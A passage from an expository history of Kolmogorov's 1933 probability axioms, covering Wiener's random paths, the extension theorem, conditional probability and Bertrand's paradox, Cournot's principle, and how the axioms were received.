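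Daniell's method extends these averages to quantities that depend on the whole path. For example, the highest point of a continuous path is the limit of its highest points at 2, 4, 8, … equally spaced times. The probability that a path has some property is the average of a quantity that equals 1 for paths with the property and 0 for all others. Wiener used this to show that a path is continuous with probability 1 and has a well-defined slope with probability 0.

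The path has no slope at a given moment because its average slope over an interval typically gets steeper as the interval shrinks. Over an interval of length *h*, the change in position has a standard deviation of √*h*, so the average slope has a standard deviation of 1/√*h*. If *h* is 1/10,000, this is 100, and the chance that the slope lies between −10 and 10 is about 8 per cent. If *h* is one millionth, the chance is about 0.8 per cent. Real particles do not behave like this over times shorter than about a hundred-millionth of a second, because their inertia matters and Einstein's formula breaks down.

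Historians disagree about how to classify this work. Genthon describes Wiener's main article, published in 1923, as based on measure theory. Shafer and Vovk respond to such readings by saying that Wiener started with average values and derived the probabilities from them. Either way, Wiener had a rigorous theory of random paths ten years before Kolmogorov's axioms, because he could use existing integration theory. This counts against the view that probability could not be rigorous until it had axioms.

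But Wiener's early articles were hard to read and, like Lundberg's work on insurance, attracted hardly any followers. Wiener explained his ideas to Fréchet in 1920 and later recalled that Fréchet did not appreciate their importance. Paul Lévy, a French specialist in probability, showed more interest but did not publish a generalisation until 1934.

### Kolmogorov's 1931 paper

Kolmogorov did pioneering work on random motion without assigning probabilities to paths. According to Kendall and colleagues, he thought about the problem in the summer of 1929 beside Lake Sevan in Armenia. His paper on it appeared in 1931.

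It concerns systems whose future depends on their present state but not on how they reached it, now called Markov processes. Its basic quantity is the transition probability P(s, x, t, A), the probability that a system in state x at time s will be in one of the states in the set A at time t. If u is later than t, then

P(s, x, u, A) = ∫ P(t, y, u, A) P(s, x, t, dy).

To get from x to A, the system must pass through some state y at the intermediate time t. The integral adds up the chances over all possible values of y.

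For example, suppose that a free telephone line is busy a minute later with probability 0.2, and a busy line is free a minute later with probability 0.5. A line that is free now can be free after one minute and still free after two, with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, or busy after one minute and free after two, with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The probability that it is free after two minutes is therefore 0.64 + 0.10 = 0.74.

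Probabilists call this the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation. The physicist Sydney Chapman had used a version of it in a 1928 paper on Brownian displacements, though he had never heard of the name when David Kendall asked him about it. Kolmogorov's main advance was to let the time intervals shrink, which turns the equation into partial differential equations like Einstein's. Kendall and colleagues date modern diffusion theory from Kolmogorov's paper and say the link to differential equations was startling at the time.

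Shafer and Vovk point out that Kolmogorov cited Bachelier but not Wiener, and gave no hint that a random process needs probabilities for its trajectories. Consistent transition probabilities were enough. So his own research on random processes had not needed the extension theorem of 1933.

### The extension theorem

Suppose that for every finite list of times we have specified a joint probability distribution for a particle's positions at those times. Two conditions are clearly necessary if these distributions are to describe one random path:

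1. Listing the same times in a different order must not change any probability.
2. Leaving a time off the list must give the distribution already specified for the remaining times.

Kolmogorov proved that these conditions are also sufficient. If they hold, exactly one countably additive probability agrees with all the specified distributions. It is defined on the smallest sigma-field that contains every event determined by a path's values at finitely many times.

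For Brownian motion the second condition requires variances to add. Take three times separated by intervals of length *a* and *b*, and let X and Y be the changes in position over the two intervals. They are independent and have average zero, so the average of XY is zero, and the average of (X + Y)² is

*a* + 2 × 0 + *b* = *a* + *b*.

If we leave out the middle time, a single interval of length *a* + *b* remains, and its specified variance is *a* + *b*, as required. A rule that set the variance to the square of the elapsed time would fail, because for intervals of 1 and 2 the variances would add up to 1 + 4 = 5, but the rule would give 9 for the whole interval.

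The total change must also follow a normal curve. The density for moving a distance y and then z − y is proportional to the exponential of −½[y²/*a* + (z − y)²/*b*]. Completing the square turns the expression in brackets into

(*a* + *b*)/(*ab*) × (y − *a*z/(*a* + *b*))² + z²/(*a* + *b*).

Integrating over y turns the first term into a constant factor that is the same for every z. The result is therefore proportional to the exponential of −z²/(2(*a* + *b*)), the normal curve with variance *a* + *b*.

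Kolmogorov's proof starts with events that depend on the path at only finitely many times, and assigns each event its probability under the distribution specified for those times. The same event can be described in several ways, because adding an irrelevant time doesn't change it, and the two conditions ensure that the probability is the same for every description. Axioms I to V then follow easily, because any two such events together involve only finitely many times and so can be compared within a single specified distribution.

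Axiom VI is the hard part. Let A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ A₃ ⊇ … be a decreasing sequence of these events, and suppose that their probabilities never fall below some L > 0. Kolmogorov showed that some path must then belong to all of them:

1. Together the events involve only countably many times t₁, t₂, t₃, …, and we can arrange matters so that Aₙ depends only on the first n.
2. Aₙ allows a certain set of positions at these n times. Inside it, choose a closed and bounded set Uₙ that loses a probability of at most ε/2ⁿ, where ε is smaller than L.
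3. Consider the paths that satisfy U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ together. The total loss is less than ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + … = ε, so these paths have positive probability. At least one such path therefore exists for every n, and we pick one.
4. The chosen paths' positions at t₁ lie in a bounded set, so some subsequence of them converges. Within that subsequence, a further subsequence also converges at t₂, and so on. Taking the first path from the first subsequence, the second from the second, and so on gives a sequence of paths that converges at every tₙ.
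5. A closed set contains the limits of its convergent sequences, so the limiting positions satisfy every Uₙ. Any path through these positions belongs to every Aₙ.

If no path belongs to all the events, their probabilities must tend to zero, as Axiom VI requires. The extension to a sigma-field follows from the general result in Chapter II.

The proof depends on the positions being numbers, because an arbitrary space may have no closed and bounded sets to provide the limits. Erik Sparre Andersen and Børge Jessen showed in 1948 that the theorem can fail in such a space, meaning that consistent finite distributions may not extend to a countably additive probability. The result Ulam had announced in 1932 covers arbitrary spaces, but only for independent trials.

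Most of the mathematics was not new. Daniell had proved a closely related theorem in September 1919, and Shafer and Vovk quote Bourbaki, a group of French mathematicians, as saying that his result already has the essential content. Jessen proved it again in 1929 and found Daniell's article just in time to add a footnote. Kolmogorov did not cite Daniell in 1933 and may not have known his result. In 1948 he and Boris Gnedenko still claimed the construction as a Soviet achievement, although Wiener and Jessen had both pointed out in 1935 that Daniell came first.

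Kolmogorov's version allows any set of times, including all the moments in an hour, whereas Daniell's allowed only a sequence. It is also explicitly a theorem about probability, which Daniell's was not. The extra generality helps a theory of continuous motion much less than it seems to.

### Why continuity is not an event

Every event in the sigma-field that Kolmogorov constructed depends on a path's positions at only countably many times. This is true of events decided at finitely many times, and taking complements and countable unions preserves it. The set of continuous paths is therefore not in the sigma-field, because positions at countably many times cannot determine whether a path is continuous. Given a continuous path and any countable list of times, we can change its position at one time that is not on the list. The new path is discontinuous but agrees with the old one at every listed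 time, so no event that depends only on those times can separate the two.

The set of continuous paths is therefore not an event, so Wiener's theorem that it has probability 1 cannot be stated. Kolmogorov noted in the book that the set of paths that stay below a fixed level at all times is not an event either, and he advised readers to formulate problems with countably many coordinates where possible.

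The finite distributions do not determine whether a path is continuous. Suppose we raise a continuous Brownian path by 1 at a single moment, chosen uniformly at random and independently of the path. For any finite list of times, the chance that this moment is on the list is zero, so the altered path has the same finite distributions as the original. But the altered path is never continuous. Countable additivity was enough to settle the similar question about convergence in coin tossing, but it cannot settle this one, because a continuous interval contains uncountably many times.

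A standard repair uses a criterion now named after Kolmogorov. It starts with the countable set of times that are fractions with denominators 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into 2ⁿ equal parts, the change over each part has variance 1/2ⁿ, and the average of its fourth power is 3/2^(2n). The probability that the size of a given change exceeds 2^(−n/8) is therefore at most 3/2^(3n/2), and the probability that any of the 2ⁿ changes does so is at most 3/2^(n/2). These bounds have a finite sum over n, so with probability 1 only finitely many values of n produce such a large change.

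From some n onwards, all the changes are then smaller than 2^(−n/8). Since these bounds also have a finite sum, the path cannot jump between nearby fractions. Taking limits gives its positions at all other times, which produces a continuous path with the correct finite distributions.

Joseph Doob gave general methods for such problems in his 1953 book on random processes, and work on them continued into the 1970s. Kendall and colleagues report that at a lunch in Amsterdam in 1954, Kolmogorov told Doob that the whole theory would now rest on Doob's work. Kolmogorov may never have wanted to begin with probabilities for paths, since as late as 1935 he recommended starting from conditional probabilities.

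### Bertrand's great circle

Conditional probability has its own difficulty with infinity. In 1889 Bertrand asked for the probability that two points chosen at random on a sphere are less than 10 minutes of arc (a sixth of a degree) apart, and he gave two different answers.

By symmetry, we can fix the first point, M. The second point must then fall within a small cap around M, which covers (1 − cos 10′)/2 of the sphere's surface, or about 2.1 millionths.

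For the other answer, Bertrand also fixed the great circle through the two points, since all great circles through M are alike. This circle has 2,160 arcs of 10 minutes each, and the second point is within 10 minutes of M only if it lies in one of the two arcs next to M. That gives a probability of 2/2,160, or about 9.3 in ten thousand, which is more than 400 times the first answer. Bertrand thought both answers were valid and the question was badly posed.

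Borel explained in 1909 that only the first method is correct. The second assumes that a random point known to lie on the great circle is equally likely to be on any arc of equal length. But the probability of lying exactly on a given circle through M is zero, so Borel replaced the circle with a thin bundle of great circles through M. The bundle's width at an angular distance θ from M is proportional to sin θ, so the second point is much less likely to be near M than 90 degrees away, where the bundle is widest. The share of the bundle's area within 10 minutes of M is (1 − cos 10′)/2, the same answer as the first method gives.

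Borel also described how such a bundle could arise in practice. If we determine longitude by astronomical observation, a small error in the angle covers a wider strip of ground at the equator than near the poles. If we rely on markers placed along each meridian, the markers have to get thinner towards the poles so that they do not overlap.

Poincaré resolved the paradox of the jewellery boxes by listing the cases properly. Borel resolved the paradox of conditioning on an event of probability zero by first conditioning on a realistic event of positive probability and then passing to the limit. Both used the classical theory carefully and needed no axioms.

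### Conditioning on an experiment

Kolmogorov sought a general definition of conditional probability, since the usual ratio gives 0/0 when the condition has probability zero. Scientists use such conditions all the time. An exact reading on a continuous scale has probability zero, and Gauss's 1809 argument for least squares started from such readings.

Kolmogorov solved this by conditioning on an experiment instead of a single event. An experiment partitions the possible outcomes into groups, and we learn from its result which group contains the actual outcome. For one throw of a die, learning whether the number is odd or even is an experiment with two groups. The conditional probability of a six is a random variable that equals 1/3 when the number is even and 0 when it is odd. Its average is ½ × 1/3 + ½ × 0 = 1/6, the unconditional probability of a six.

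The general definition preserves this averaging. Let *u* be the result of the experiment and let B be an event. The conditional probability of B given *u* is a function f of the result such that, for every set A of possible results,

P(B happens and *u* is in A) = ∫ f(*u*), taken over the results in A and weighted by their probabilities.

For example, pick a number X uniformly between 0 and 1, then toss a coin that lands heads with probability X. The probability that X is at most *a* and the coin lands heads is *a*²/2. Since the integral of x from 0 to *a* is also *a*²/2, the function f(x) = x meets the requirement. The probability of heads given X = 0.3 is therefore 0.3, even though the event X = 0.3 has probability zero.

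The Radon–Nikodym theorem guarantees that such a function exists. If P and Q are finite measures, and Q(A) is zero whenever P(A) is zero, then some function f gives Q(A) as the integral of f over A with respect to P. We can think of f as a density, like the mass density we integrate over part of an object to get that part's mass. Here P(A) is the probability that *u* is in A, and Q(A) is the probability that *u* is in A and B happens. Q(A) cannot exceed P(A), so it is zero whenever P(A) is.

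Lebesgue proved the theorem for the line in 1904, Radon gave a more general version in 1913, and Otton Nikodym extended it to abstract spaces in 1930. Three years later, Kolmogorov became the first to use it to define conditional probability. Shafer and Vovk credit Nikodym with the mathematics. Kendall and colleagues also stress that Kolmogorov's treatment would have been impossible without Nikodym, but they value Kolmogorov's step more highly than Shafer and Vovk do, because the theory of random processes could not develop without a general account of conditioning. Of the two constructions, the definition of conditional probability has the better claim to be a real addition, because it put a recent theorem to a new use.

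The function f is unique only up to a set of results with probability zero. In the coin example, we could set f(0.3) to 0.9 without changing any integral. The definition therefore determines the conditional probabilities as a family, but not the value for any single result of probability zero.

### One circle, two answers

Kolmogorov applied his definition to Bertrand's problem. Suppose a point chosen at random on a globe lies on the Greenwich meridian, extended to a full circle through both poles. What is the probability that it is within 30 degrees of the equator?

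If we learned this by measuring longitude, the circle belongs to a family of meridian circles. The neighbouring circles form one of Borel's bundles, wide at the equator and narrow at the poles. The probability is the share of the bundle's area within 30 degrees of the equator, which is sin 30°, or 1/2.

We could instead measure how far the point is from the plane of the circle. The neighbouring circles are then parallel to it and form a band of uniform width, so arcs of equal length are equally likely to contain the point. The arcs within 30 degrees of the equator cover 120 of the 360 degrees, so the point lies on them with probability 1/3.

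*The axiomatic melting pot* gives the paradox in a similar form, where a random point is uniformly distributed on the equator but not on any meridian. Kolmogorov concluded that conditioning on an isolated event of probability zero makes no sense. A circle has a conditional distribution only as a member of a partition, and different partitions give it different distributions.

Shafer and Vovk consider this explicitness about partitions an advance, but they argue that Borel's explanation is still needed. Borel also asked for a measurement that could produce the partition, at least approximately. Lévy's 1959 example shows what can happen without one. Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1, and two numbers are in the same group if they differ by a rational number. Each group is countable, so it has probability zero. Any event made up of whole groups has probability 0 or 1, so under Kolmogorov's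 definition X is still uniform between 0 and 1 after we learn its group, and the probability that it belongs to that group is still zero. Lévy rejected the question of what happens when we learn the group, because no real measurement could have such a group as its result.

Jean Dieudonné found another failure in 1948. Kolmogorov's definition allows exceptions on a set of probability zero for each event, and there may be uncountably many events. In Dieudonné's example, no choice of the functions makes the conditional probabilities for a given result satisfy the axioms. Gnedenko and Kolmogorov in 1949 and David Blackwell in 1956 stated extra conditions that exclude such cases. The usual models, with numbers or lists of numbers as outcomes, meet these conditions.

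### Should conditional probability come first?

In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, people usually worked out the probability of one event given another from the situation itself, then multiplied it by the probability of the other event to get the probability of both. Kolmogorov reversed this order by starting with joint probabilities and defining conditional probabilities from them.

Several later writers wanted to make the probability of A given B the basic notion again, and in the 1950s the philosopher Karl Popper and the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi each proposed axioms that did so. Popper's system allows conditions of probability zero. Rényi was more interested in cases where the total measure is infinite, so that no unconditional probability exists. His theory can handle de Finetti's lottery over all whole numbers. Given that the winning number is at most ten, each of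 the first ten tickets has probability 1/10.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2003 that the ratio is not a correct analysis of conditional probability. The probability that a random point on the Earth is in the western hemisphere, given that it is on the equator, is surely 1/2, but the ratio is 0/0. Any possible event should also have probability 1 given itself, and Lévy's example shows that Kolmogorov's more general definition can violate this. Hájek's objection also covers conditions that have no probability. I can know that a coin has probability 1/2 of landing heads if I toss it, without having assigned any probability to my tossing it.

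Measure theorists reply that conditioning on an event of probability zero has no definite answer until someone says what was measured. Mosegaard and Curtis claimed in a 2024 preprint that the paradox makes Bayes's theorem unusable for continuous quantities. Yan, Mills and colleagues answered in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026) that statisticians condition on a random variable, which gives a family of distributions, and then insert the observed value. One can check the family by averaging over it and comparing the result with ordinary probabilities, but this test isn't available for a single distribution attached to an isolated event of probability zero.

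One example in the preprint takes two independent random numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1, and conditions on their being equal. The first number is below 1/2 with probability 1/2 if we learn that their difference is 0, but with probability 1/4 if we learn that their ratio is 1. The probabilities differ because a small error in the ratio allows a larger gap between large numbers than between small ones. Yan and colleagues therefore leave it to the modeller to specify which quantity is observed.

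Another proposal uses distance to choose one answer. *The lion in the attic* (2020) defines a standard conditional distribution for smooth curves and surfaces in ordinary space, based on the distances between points. In the globe example, widening the circle by the same distance everywhere gives the parallel band and the answer 1/3. But the answer then depends on how distance is measured. On a flat map with longitude and latitude as its axes, a strip of equal width around the meridian is a bundle of meridians, and the answer is 1/2.

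The averaging requirement is the measure theorist's strongest argument. Suppose that every great circle had a single conditional distribution, whatever family it belonged to. By symmetry that distribution should be uniform, so on every meridian circle the point would have probability 1/3 of being within 30 degrees of the equator. But this region covers half the globe, so the overall probability is 1/2, not the 1/3 that averaging over the circles would give. The fair lottery over all whole numbers leads to the same kind of conflict. Anyone who insists on one answer per event has to accept such conflicts, which Kolmogorov avoids by letting the answer depend on the family.

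This reply does not cover Hájek's coin, where the condition has no probability. A defender of the ratio formula can say that the model should include only the toss, so that 1/2 is an ordinary probability. That works in practice, but the defender then concedes that people often know a conditional probability before they have a joint distribution. In his 1931 paper, for example, Kolmogorov took as given the transition probabilities conditional on the present state, which often has probability zero.

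## How the axioms are connected to observation

The six axioms do not refer to chance. The areas of regions inside a square of area 1 satisfy them just as the probabilities of dice rolls do, so using the theory requires a further rule that links its numbers to what happens. Kolmogorov covered this in a two-page section of his first chapter, titled "The relation to the world of experience". He adapted the title from a section of von Mises's 1931 textbook and acknowledged in a footnote that he had largely followed von Mises's model. Vovk reports that Kolmogorov greatly expanded the version in his lecture notes and at first called the section "Empirical justification of the axioms".

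### Principles A and B

Kolmogorov starts with a set of conditions that one can repeat without limit, such as tossing a coin twice. One lists every result that seems possible beforehand, which here means the four combinations of heads and tails. "Both tosses give the same result" is then an event made up of two of them. Under certain further conditions, which Kolmogorov chose not to discuss, each event has a probability with two properties:

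- Principle A: if one repeats the conditions a large number of times, it is practically certain that the frequency of the event will differ only slightly from its probability.
- Principle B: if the probability is very small, it is practically certain that the event will not happen when one realises the conditions once.

If the coin is fair, the two tosses agree with probability 1/2. By Principle A, we can expect about 5,000 agreements in 10,000 repetitions. Principle B does not apply, because 1/2 is not small.

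Kolmogorov used Principle A to justify his first five axioms. He assumed that the events form a field and have probabilities, which covers Axioms I and II and part of III. A frequency is never negative, and an event that happens every time has frequency 1, which suggests the rest of Axiom III and Axiom IV. For Axiom V, he used the fact that when A and B are mutually exclusive, such as totals of seven and eleven on one roll of two dice, the frequency of "A or B" is the sum of their frequencies. If all three frequencies are within 0.001 of their probabilities, the probability of "A or B" differs from the sum of the other two by at most 0.003. Longer series make this margin as small as one likes, so requiring exact equality is natural.

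Kolmogorov then makes two remarks. In the first, he warns that when many statements are each practically certain, it may not be practically certain that all of them are true. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket is practically certain to lose, but one of them will win. For the same reason, Principle A does not imply that the frequency will be close to the probability in every one of a very large number of long series. The second remark concerns events of probability zero, and is harder to reconcile with the rest of the book.

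### From moral certainty to Cournot's principle

Principle B was more than two centuries old. Bernoulli's theorem shows that the frequency in a long series is very probably close to the probability. In 1713 Bernoulli proposed treating such a high probability as "moral certainty", which allowed him to estimate an unknown probability from an observed frequency. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon set the threshold for moral certainty at 9,999/10,000. He thought physical certainty, such as that the sun will rise, differs from moral certainty only in degree.

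The French mathematician and economist Antoine-Augustin Cournot made a stronger claim in 1843. A heavy cone could in theory balance on its tip, but the probability is vanishingly small, and Cournot called such an event physically impossible. He said that the mathematical theory gets objective content only by treating events of vanishingly small probability as physically impossible. According to Shafer and Vovk, he seems to have been the first to say so explicitly. Martin, in *Probabilités et philosophie des mathématiques chez Cournot*, explains that Cournot needed such a claim because he had made the calculus of probability a purely mathematical theory and then had to work out how far its applications reach.

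Cournot's principle is the rule that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. Fréchet proposed the name only in 1949. He later preferred "the principle of Buffon and Cournot", but nobody else adopted that name. *La valeur objective du calcul des probabilités selon Cournot* argues that Cournot's own principle of physical impossibility differs from the one that later authors named after him.

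Several of Kolmogorov's contemporaries held the principle. Borel had discussed the practical meaning of very small probabilities since 1906, and in 1939 he set thresholds below which one can neglect them: 10⁻⁶ on the human scale, 10⁻¹⁵ on the scale of the Earth and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the scale of the cosmos. The probability that a fair coin lands heads on every toss falls below these thresholds at 20, 50 and 167 tosses. Hadamard noted that the exact probabilities often do not matter. If someone throws a cup of sand, some grains may be more likely than others to land first, but the chance is negligible for any particular grain.

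Paul Lévy, Hadamard's student, argued in a 1925 book that only Cournot's principle connects probability to reality. Equally likely cases are enough for the mathematics, but Lévy thought they yield only subjective probabilities. In his view, combining Bernoulli's theorem with the principle makes a probability a physical constant, which one measures by frequency as one measures a length or a weight. Kolmogorov had cited the book in 1931 and had talked with Lévy at length in France. In Russia, the statistician Aleksandr Chuprov had promoted the principle since 1910 and, like Kolmogorov, started from a repeatable system of conditions.

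*Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) points out that the principle is false without the words "singled out in advance", because events of very small probability happen all the time. Each order of a shuffled pack of 52 cards has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸, far below Borel's cosmic threshold, yet every shuffle produces one. But we can safely predict that the shuffle will not produce an order that somebody wrote down beforehand.

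*A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (Shafer, 2010) adds two limits to the principle. Someone has to decide how small a probability must be to count as negligible, and the principle gives a direct meaning only to probabilities close to 0 or 1. A probability of 0.3 gets its meaning indirectly, through predictions about long series.

### The strong and weak forms

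Cournot's principle has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, an event of very small probability that we choose before a single trial will not happen on that trial. In the weak form, such an event will happen only rarely in repeated trials. Borel, Lévy and Kolmogorov stated the strong form, and Chuprov the weak one.

Together with Bernoulli's theorem, the strong form implies that the frequency in a particular long series will be close to the probability, while the weak form implies only that it usually will be. The Italian mathematician Guido Castelnuovo made the weaker conclusion his "empirical law of chance" in 1919, and Fréchet adopted it.

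The difference matters to anyone with only one set of data. An actuary who estimates a death rate from a single table of 10,000 lives has to assume this table is not one of the rare misleading ones. The weak form does not justify that assumption. Kolmogorov wrote in 1956 that it is reasonable only if we have some reason to think the case at hand has "no special features".

The strong form is also a direct basis for statistical tests. If a hypothesis gives a very small probability to an event we chose beforehand, and the event happens, we reject the hypothesis. But statisticians use far larger probabilities than Borel's. At the usual 5 per cent level, a test rejects about one true hypothesis in twenty, so a single rejection is well short of practical certainty.

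### The German objections

Von Kries rejected moral certainty in 1886. He accepted Bernoulli's theorem as mathematics, but thought it showed only that a large gap between frequency and probability is as unlikely as some other unlikely event, such as a long run of successes. He considered what will actually happen a separate question. In his 1903 textbook, Czuber named Bernoulli, Buffon and others as advocates of moral certainty and said they were all wrong, because an event can happen however small its probability. Mathematicians who wrote in German nevertheless treated events of probability zero as impossible. Borel and his French colleagues regarded zero probability as only an idealisation of very small probability.

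Shafer and Vovk point out that the dispute had little effect on conduct. Cournot would say that a very improbable event will not happen, and von Kries would say that it is as unlikely as other events we do not expect. Both would act as if it will not happen. Von Kries's objection is logically correct, since no theorem about probabilities can rule out an event with positive probability. But accepting it leaves the theory without predictions that an observation could contradict.

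### Does Principle A follow from Principle B?

Borel and Lévy thought that one principle was enough, because the law of large numbers seems to turn Principle B into Principle A. Suppose that an event has probability p in each of n independent trials. Its frequency has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The probability that a quantity differs from its average by more than ε is at most its variance divided by ε². Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, the probability that the frequency misses p by more than ε is at most

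p(1 − p)/(nε²) ≤ 1/(4nε²).

For a million trials and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound is 1/(4 × 1,000,000 × 0.0001) = 1/400, or 0.0025. If we count this as very small, we can apply Principle B to the whole series, treated as a single trial, and conclude that the frequency will be within 0.01 of p. Buffon would not have accepted 0.0025 as negligible, but the true probability is far smaller than the bound. The frequency has a standard deviation of at most 0.0005, so a gap of 0.01 is at least 20 standard deviations and has a probability below 10⁻⁸⁰.

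This argument assumes that the trials are independent, which is not part of Principle B. Suppose someone draws a coin at random from a bag holding a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin, then tosses it a million times. Before the draw, each toss has probability 1/2 of landing heads, but the share of heads will be either 0 or 1. Principle B, applied to one toss, gives no reason to reject the value 1/2. Applying it to the whole series gives the right prediction only if one knows that the tosses are not independent.

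Galvan (2024) explains in *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* that the classical definition of probability automatically gave the probabilities for a series of trials. If one trial has k equally likely outcomes, n trials have kⁿ sequences, which the classical definition also treats as equally likely, so the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its outcomes. In Kolmogorov's system, the probabilities are separate from the experiment, and the axioms don't require the probabilities for a series to be products. Galvan concludes that Kolmogorov therefore had to add Principle A to connect probability with frequency.

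Galvan would instead apply Principle B to any number of repetitions and state the multiplication of probabilities as part of the principle. He proves that at most one assignment of probabilities can then fit a given experiment. If two assignments fit, one giving an event probability 0.5 and the other 0.6, then in a long enough series the event's frequency would be practically certain to be close to 0.5 and also to 0.6, but it cannot be close to both.

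### Why Kolmogorov kept both principles

In an August 2026 analysis, Vovk considers four explanations for the second principle, including these three. Kolmogorov may have thought that Principle B does not apply to a series of trials as a whole, but that would severely restrict the theory's use. He may have allowed for trials that are not independent, as his student Albert Shiryaev implicitly suggested. Or he may have thought that a probability of zero becomes less accurate as one combines more trials, which Vovk finds hard to reconcile with Kolmogorov's rigour.

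Vovk finds a fourth explanation most convincing. Even if Principle A follows from Principle B, Kolmogorov needed it to explain how one could measure a probability and to justify the first five axioms. The section's working title supports this, since it referred to an empirical justification of the axioms. The order of the argument also supports it, because the law of large numbers is a theorem that depends on the axioms. Deriving Principle A from that law and then using Principle A to justify the axioms would be circular. Shiryaev's explanation is compatible with this one, and the two together probably account for Kolmogorov's choice.

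### Observing an event of probability zero

In his second remark, Kolmogorov notes that an event of probability zero need not be impossible. By Principle B, it is practically certain not to happen on a single trial. But he adds that it may still happen in a long enough series of n trials, with a frequency of, for example, 1/n.

This conflicts with the usual theory. If the number of trials is fixed, the probability that the event happens at least once is at most 0 + 0 + … + 0 = 0, whether or not the trials are independent. In an infinite series of trials, countable additivity gives the same answer.

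Vovk shows that the remark is nevertheless compatible with Axioms I to V, provided nobody fixes the number of trials in advance. He does this with his model that violates Axiom VI, in which an event with probability zero on every trial is certain to happen eventually. In one version the event happens exactly once, and a fair lottery over all whole numbers, like de Finetti's, determines when. An observer who stops as soon as it happens, on trial n, records a frequency of 1/n. No experiment of fixed length could distinguish this model from one in which the event never happens.

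Kolmogorov stated Axiom VI only after the remark, so the remark fits the axioms stated before it but not the full system. The second Russian edition of 1974 has milder wording and omits the example of 1/n. The conflict is harmless for users because it concerns only series with no limit set in advance.

### A connection that users already had

Kolmogorov could connect the axioms to observation in two pages because his readers already knew how to use probabilities. He did not specify how small a "very small" probability is, how long a series of trials has to be, or under what conditions an event has a probability at all. Shafer and Vovk conjecture that he had in mind the three sources of probabilities that von Mises had listed: gambling devices, statistical regularities and physical theory. In a 1951 encyclopaedia article, Kolmogorov wrote that the existence of a definite probability is a hypothesis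 that one must verify or justify in each case.

People in each of these fields had their own ways of connecting probabilities to observations. Finlaison had counted deaths among annuitants, telephone companies could count lost calls, and Karl Pearson had calculated how often a fair die would produce results as uneven as the observed ones. They compared frequencies with probabilities, as in Principle A, or rejected a hypothesis because something improbable had happened, as in Principle B. In a 2022 survey listed among the Game-Theoretic Probability and Finance Project's *Working Papers*, Shafer collects versions of Cournot's principle from several centuries and suggests that the idea developed more continuously than people sometimes suppose.

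Kolmogorov therefore took the axioms' connection to observation from earlier probabilists. This is stronger evidence of consolidation than the mathematics alone, because a formal system can be complete and consistent without anyone knowing what its numbers refer to. But he combined these ideas in a new way. Hadamard and Lévy had used equally likely cases to justify the rules of probability and Cournot's principle to apply them. Kolmogorov kept Cournot's principle but used frequencies to justify the rules, which combined the French approach with von Mises's.

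### Kolmogorov's complaint of 1963

Few people took up the two principles. Harald Cramér repeated them in his 1946 textbook, although he treated Principle B as a special case of Principle A, which is true only of the weak form. Shafer and Vovk know of no other textbook that adopted them. Joseph Doob argued in 1941 that mathematicians should leave the meaning of probability statements to the people who use them. By the early 1960s, Cournot's principle was no longer widely understood or accepted as a foundation for probability, according to Shafer's *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency* (2006).

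In 1963 Kolmogorov complained that his axioms had been so successful as pure mathematics that many mathematicians had lost interest in how probability theory can be applied. He was partly responsible, since he had published little on the question. Shafer and Vovk think writing about it at length would have been very dangerous in the Soviet Union.

In his 1939 letter to Fréchet, Kolmogorov wrote that only a theory of large but finite collectives reflects experience truthfully, and that nobody could make such a theory purely formal. He tried to do so in *On tables of random numbers* (1963). There he called a finite table of zeros and ones random, relative to a given set of selection algorithms, if the frequency of ones stays stable in the parts of the table that those algorithms select. In *Kolmogorov's contributions to the foundations of probability*, Vovk and Shafer (2003) treat this as the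 second of three stages in his work on foundations, between the axioms and the theory of algorithmic randomness that he began in 1965. In his preface to the 1974 Russian edition of the 1933 book, Kolmogorov pointed out a basic limitation of its two pages on how the axioms relate to observation and referred readers to this later work.

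## How the axioms were received and what they changed

Mathematicians took about twenty years to make the 1933 axioms the usual starting point for research and advanced teaching. Reviewers praised Kolmogorov's book when it appeared, but for the rest of the decade most specialists treated his approach as one of several.

### Early reviews and later memories

William Feller, a young mathematician in Kiel, wrote the warmest review in 1934. Shafer and Vovk quote him calling the axiom system "certainly the simplest imaginable". Henry Rietz of Iowa was more cautious and called the book an important contribution towards a more logical development of the subject. Two German reviewers, Karl Dörge and Gustav Doetsch, were neutral, and both contrasted the book with a theory by Erhard Tornier that stayed closer to frequencies and did not rely on countable additivity.

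Besides Ulam and Łomnicki, the few people who used the axioms at once included Eberhard Hopf and Joseph Doob, who tried in 1934 to make some of Fisher's statistical results rigorous. Harald Cramér based a course in Stockholm on Kolmogorov's book in 1934–35, according to Sundberg's *Harald Cramér, Willy Feller and the 'Institute'*.

Some later recollections make the change sound more sudden. Lévy wrote in 1970 that when the book reached him he realised what a chance he had lost. Shafer and Vovk distrust this recollection, because his memoir suggests that Lévy had thought of nearly everything first. He seems to have noticed one of the book's theorems only in 1936, and he never used the axioms in his own research. Mark Kac, who studied under Steinhaus in Lwów, wrote in 1985 that the book had turned probability into a respectable branch of pure mathematics. But in 1982 he had recalled that people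 in Lwów took little notice of it and that its abstractness frightened him away.

Doob gave a more detailed account in an interview with his former student J. Laurie Snell. He said the book appeared when he was "desperately trying to find out what the subject was all about", and that it gave him definitions he could work with. He admitted that he had completely missed the point of its section on infinite-dimensional spaces until he constructed some probabilities on such spaces himself.

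### The Geneva colloquium

The main dispute about foundations at the Geneva colloquium of October 1937 concerned von Mises's collectives. Wald presented his proof that collectives exist, and the participants accepted it. Cramér, de Finetti, Feller, Fréchet and Lévy nevertheless argued against using collectives as the foundation of probability, and apparently nobody defended the approach. Von Mises and Kolmogorov were absent, though each sent a written contribution.

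Those who rejected collectives did not necessarily adopt Kolmogorov's system. Feller said that most modern theoretical research started from it, but Neyman presented a modernised classical theory at the same meeting without mentioning Kolmogorov. In Italy, Cantelli debated von Mises throughout the 1930s without citing Kolmogorov either.

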